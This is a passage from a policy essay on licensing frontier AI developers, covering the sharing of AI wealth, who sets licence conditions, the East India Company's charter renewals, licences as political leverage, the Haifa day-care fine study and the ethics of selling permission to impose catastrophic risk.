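Plan A's scheme works much like a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. A company that has to buy a permit for each robot earns less from the robot, just as if the state had taxed it, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues, who survey ways of sharing the gains from AI, count a basic income paid for by capital taxes among the policies most likely to reduce inequality lastingly. Once hardware earns all the income in the economy, a person's income is

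(1 − τ)rK + T

where K is the hardware that person owns, r is what each unit earns, τ is the share that the state takes and T is the dividend.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Suppose people own hardware as unequally as they now own shares, with a coefficient of 0.9. If the state takes half of the income from hardware and divides it equally, the coefficient for that income falls to 0.45, close to the present 0.42, but the coefficient for ownership stays at 0.9.

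Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would spread the technology among companies by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. But those companies can still have few owners, and a later government could stop the dividend while the owners kept their machines.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaska's constitution bars the state from spending the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on each year's budget.

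An essay from Epoch AI compares proposals partly by how much control over capital they give citizens. It accepts that people who own nothing could receive payments indefinitely, because taxpayers already support a legal system that makes each of them pay. But it also accepts that people might understandably want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the rich.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public direct ownership by having the government own half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). An independent seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent Americans' interest in the companies. Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend to pay every American $1,000 a year.

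His arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of some 340 million people. But large technology companies now pay out far less than 5% of their value each year, and some AI developers lose money. A commission that needed the cash would have to press the companies to earn more, although it could also use its half of the votes to press them to be careful.

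Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on AI risk for decades, prefers voluntary ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop advanced AI under a government's rules and let investors worldwide buy shares. He also wants stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. He calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical and more inclusive than a secret national project, especially if time is short.

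Plan A pays every American adult the same amount, whereas Bostrom's model pays people according to what they invest. If an AI company's shares rise tenfold, a family that bought $10,000 worth gains $90,000 and a family without savings gains nothing. Governments and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but a poor country's government can't buy many. Shareholders also don't necessarily control the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of the shares.

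Broad share ownership could still slow a race, because people who own shares in every developer don't care which one wins. In the example from the first section, the two developers earn 100 between them if both finish testing, 90 if one rushes and 80 if both rush. An investor with equal stakes in both therefore wants both to finish testing. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3–7% higher because the same investors owned stakes in competing airlines, which suggests that managers respond to such owners. Other economists have since disputed the result. Competition law might also forbid an agreement between developers not to rush.

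### Who would set the conditions

Under most of the AI proposals, the public would have little direct influence over licence conditions. Salvador leaves the conditions to a board of officials and independent experts, ControlAI to appointed commissioners, and Hadfield and Clark partly to private certifiers. The public elects the politicians who appoint the board members, the commissioners and the people who license the certifiers.

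American agencies must also publish most proposed rules and let anyone comment. The process works better for companies with lawyers than for everyone else, and it is easy to corrupt. When the FCC asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side. Language models make it even easier to write millions of comments that all look different.

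Decisions are harder still when two governments have to agree. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build an AI system that keeps learning after release. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety cases that depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think the idea is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and yelling on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the countries ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

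*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an internet forum, objects that Plan A is only half of an agreement because it explains in detail how each country would watch the other's computers, but not how the two would decide which uses to permit. The critic points out that agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was supposed to do. Under Plan A, each country could also cripple the other's economy by destroying its data centres. A government would want to know how the two sides would settle disputes before accepting that risk.

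The critic also doubts the gap is an oversight, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks full transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation, even if countries had to improvise case by case.

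That reply answers the charge that the plan is worse than nothing, but not the critic's main point, that governments may refuse to sign an agreement with so little in it. A default rule would help. The agreement could ban any practice that the two governments hadn't both approved, so the more cautious government would prevail, and China's company would have had to stop without any telephone call. Or it could allow a practice unless both objected, which would favor the less cautious government. The two governments might not agree on either default, but they would at least be arguing about one rule in advance instead of about every discovery as it came.

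Other countries would have even less say. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Their citizens' first payments would be less than 3% of what Americans got.

### Renewal and the East India Company

A licence with an end date lets the public's representatives change the terms when it expires, without proving that the holder has done anything wrong. This idea was tried longest with the English, later British, East India Company. Elizabeth I gave the company a monopoly of English trade with Asia on 31 December 1600, for 15 years. By the late eighteenth century it ruled much of India with its own army, but it still needed Parliament to renew its privileges about every 20 years.

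| Renewal | What Parliament changed |
|---|---|
| 1793 | The company had to carry up to 3,000 tons of other merchants' goods a year |
| 1813 | It lost its monopoly of trade with India, apart from tea, and had to set aside 100,000 rupees a year for education there |
| 1833 | It lost its monopoly of the China trade and had to stop trading altogether, but went on governing India |
| 1853 | It kept its powers only until Parliament decided otherwise, and had to fill civil service posts by competition |

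Parliament removed the East India Company's valuable monopoly in stages, while the company kept doing the work that the state needed from it. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a rebellion in 1857.

The company also used its money to influence the terms. An inquiry in 1695 found that it had paid large bribes to secure a new charter. Its former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, went to the Tower of London, and the House of Commons impeached one of the king's chief ministers, the Duke of Leeds, though his case never came to trial. In 1698, when the government needed money for its debts, the company openly offered to lend it £700,000, but a rival group won the trade by offering £2 million. The old company then bought a large share of the rival's stock, and by 1709 the two had merged into a single monopoly.

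In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox tried to put the East India Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. Many members of Parliament owned the company's stock or had made their fortunes in its service. The company campaigned against Fox's bill, George III let lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The company accepted a milder law from William Pitt the following year.

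Renewal was also a slow remedy. The Bengal famine of 1769–70 killed millions of people while the company kept taxing the survivors. Parliament imposed serious controls in 1773, before the charter was due for renewal, because the company had run out of money and needed a loan of £1.4 million. The Indians who suffered most from the company's conduct had no vote at any renewal.

The company's history suggests that AI licences should have much shorter terms than 20 years, and that the treasury should not come to depend on the holders. A developer that paid for half the government's budget could negotiate its renewal much as the company did. Short terms weaken the threat of revocation and discourage investment, but conditions could expire more often than the licence. For example, a developer might have a ten-year licence with safety conditions that the regulator rewrites every two years.

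People affected by a licence need a right to take part in its renewal. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local residents asked the FCC not to renew the licence of WLBT, a television station in Mississippi that they accused of promoting segregation and ignoring its many Black viewers. The FCC ruled that viewers had no right to be heard. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1966, and when the FCC renewed the licence anyway, the court cancelled the renewal in 1969.

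Lawmakers can also reduce such rights. In 1996 Congress extended the maximum term of broadcasting licences to eight years and barred the FCC from considering a rival applicant unless it had first refused to renew the existing holder's licence. A station can therefore keep its licence even if a rival would serve the public better.

### Licences as a political weapon

A government that can refuse to renew licences can use that power to threaten its critics. In September 1972, during the Watergate affair, President Nixon said privately that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, rival applicants, some with links to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defence had cost more than $1 million.

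A regulator's threat can work without any formal step. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said of the broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours, though it brought him back six days later. Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and had said it would drop the programme, was seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger. Nexstar denied any connection, but a large part of the problem is that people outside the company cannot easily check whether that is true.

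Frontier developers would be at least as exposed as broadcasters, since a delay of a few months could make one of them lose its lead. The government might also favour a developer it partly owned. According to Benzinga, OpenAI reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and a regulator who halved the company's value by suspending its licence would cost the government $25 billion. The same regulator would also decide whether to license the company's competitors.

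The proposals rely mainly on fair procedure, such as the clear legal entitlements that Mark and Scher recommend, and on independence, such as ControlAI's bipartisan commission or Ball's competing certifiers. Formal independence may not be enough. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Democratic members of several American commissions with similar designs, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. Courts can help afterwards, but they are slow. The National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers in 2018 to drop it. It took until 2024 for the Supreme Court to hold unanimously, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that an official may not use her power over licensed companies to punish someone else's speech.

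The form of the licence also affects how much discretion officials have. An auction gives them fewer chances to do favours than a hearing does, and they can count compute more objectively than they can judge a safety case. Risk weights restore that discretion, because a president who wanted to hurt one developer could press evaluators to raise that developer's weight. A fixed deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would limit the damage.

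This objection is stronger if the government would otherwise have no power over frontier models, because a licence would then create an opportunity for abuse. But the American government already stopped Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 with a private letter that gave no details of the danger. A developer would be safer from abuse under a licence with a published standard and a right of appeal than it is now.

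### When a fine becomes a price

The other objection is that selling permission may make developers feel free to do harm because they have paid. The usual evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and if they were late, a teacher had to wait with the child.

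For four weeks the researchers only recorded how many parents came late. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. More parents then came late at the six centres, and after a few weeks the number settled at roughly twice its original level. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week, but lateness stayed high through the end of the study in the 20th week.

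Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Once lateness had a price, they could treat it as a service they bought. If that is right, the state can't easily undo the mistake by withdrawing the price.

The experiment is limited evidence. Only six centres, all in one city, imposed the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves offered a second explanation, in which parents who had feared that the centre might expel their child learned from the fine that the worst penalty was $3. The fine was also tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

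The size of a payment or fee seems to matter. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, published the same year, the same two economists gave students a 50-question test. Unpaid students got about 28 right, those paid a very small amount per correct answer got 23, and those paid ten times as much got about 35. A study of video rentals by Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next film on time, especially if the fee was large, but the effect wore off quickly.

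For AI, the day-care result is mostly a warning about small penalties. A large developer could easily treat Illinois's fines as a charge for ignoring the law. A permit that costs billions will change what a company does, even if nobody there feels guilty. But some of the caution at AI companies comes from employees who object to dangerous work, and they may find it harder to object once the company holds a permit for it.

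### Selling a risk that other people bear

Some philosophers would object to the sale even if it reduced the harm. In *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute* (1997), Michael Sandel distinguishes a fine, which marks an act as wrong, from a fee, which only charges for it. A rich hiker who drops a can in the Grand Canyon and cheerfully pays the fine has mistaken it for a fee. In 1994, Robert Goodin compared pollution permits with the indulgences that the medieval Church sold to sinners. One of his objections was that the seller had no right to make the sale.

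Goodin's complaint, applied to AI, is that a government can't sell a developer the right to endanger people without their consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries follow the plan. Rodriguez and Cox call the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but say every alternative is worse.

The usual reply is that societies allow risks, such as those from driving, without asking each person. Cars kill around 40,000 Americans a year, or about one in 8,500, but most people who face that risk also drive or depend on others who do. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people may impose on each other the risks they share in creating, and owe compensation when they impose much more risk than they bear in return. Five or ten AI developers impose a risk on 8 billion people, almost none of whom could impose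 a comparable risk in return.

The dividend is hard to count as compensation for the risk of death, partly because no one could collect it after a catastrophe that killed everyone. American transport officials value the prevention of one death at more than $13 million, which would put a 15% risk of death at about $2 million. On Plan A's figures, Americans would receive that much by about 2036, but an adult in India, with about $10,000 a year in 2035, would receive far less. The calculation is also unsound, because officials base their figure on small risks, such as the extra pay for a slightly more dangerous job. Someone who accepts $1,300 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily accept $13 million for certain death.

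The objection doesn't apply equally to every licence. The state arguably sells a right to endanger people if it sells permits with no safety conditions. It doesn't if developers must first show that their systems are acceptably safe, and it can then charge for the licence as it charges for a driving test. Giving away permits with no safety conditions would be no better on this view, since the state would still be granting the same right. The people at risk can reasonably demand a low limit on the danger and a say in setting it, but Plan A offers most of them only a small payment.
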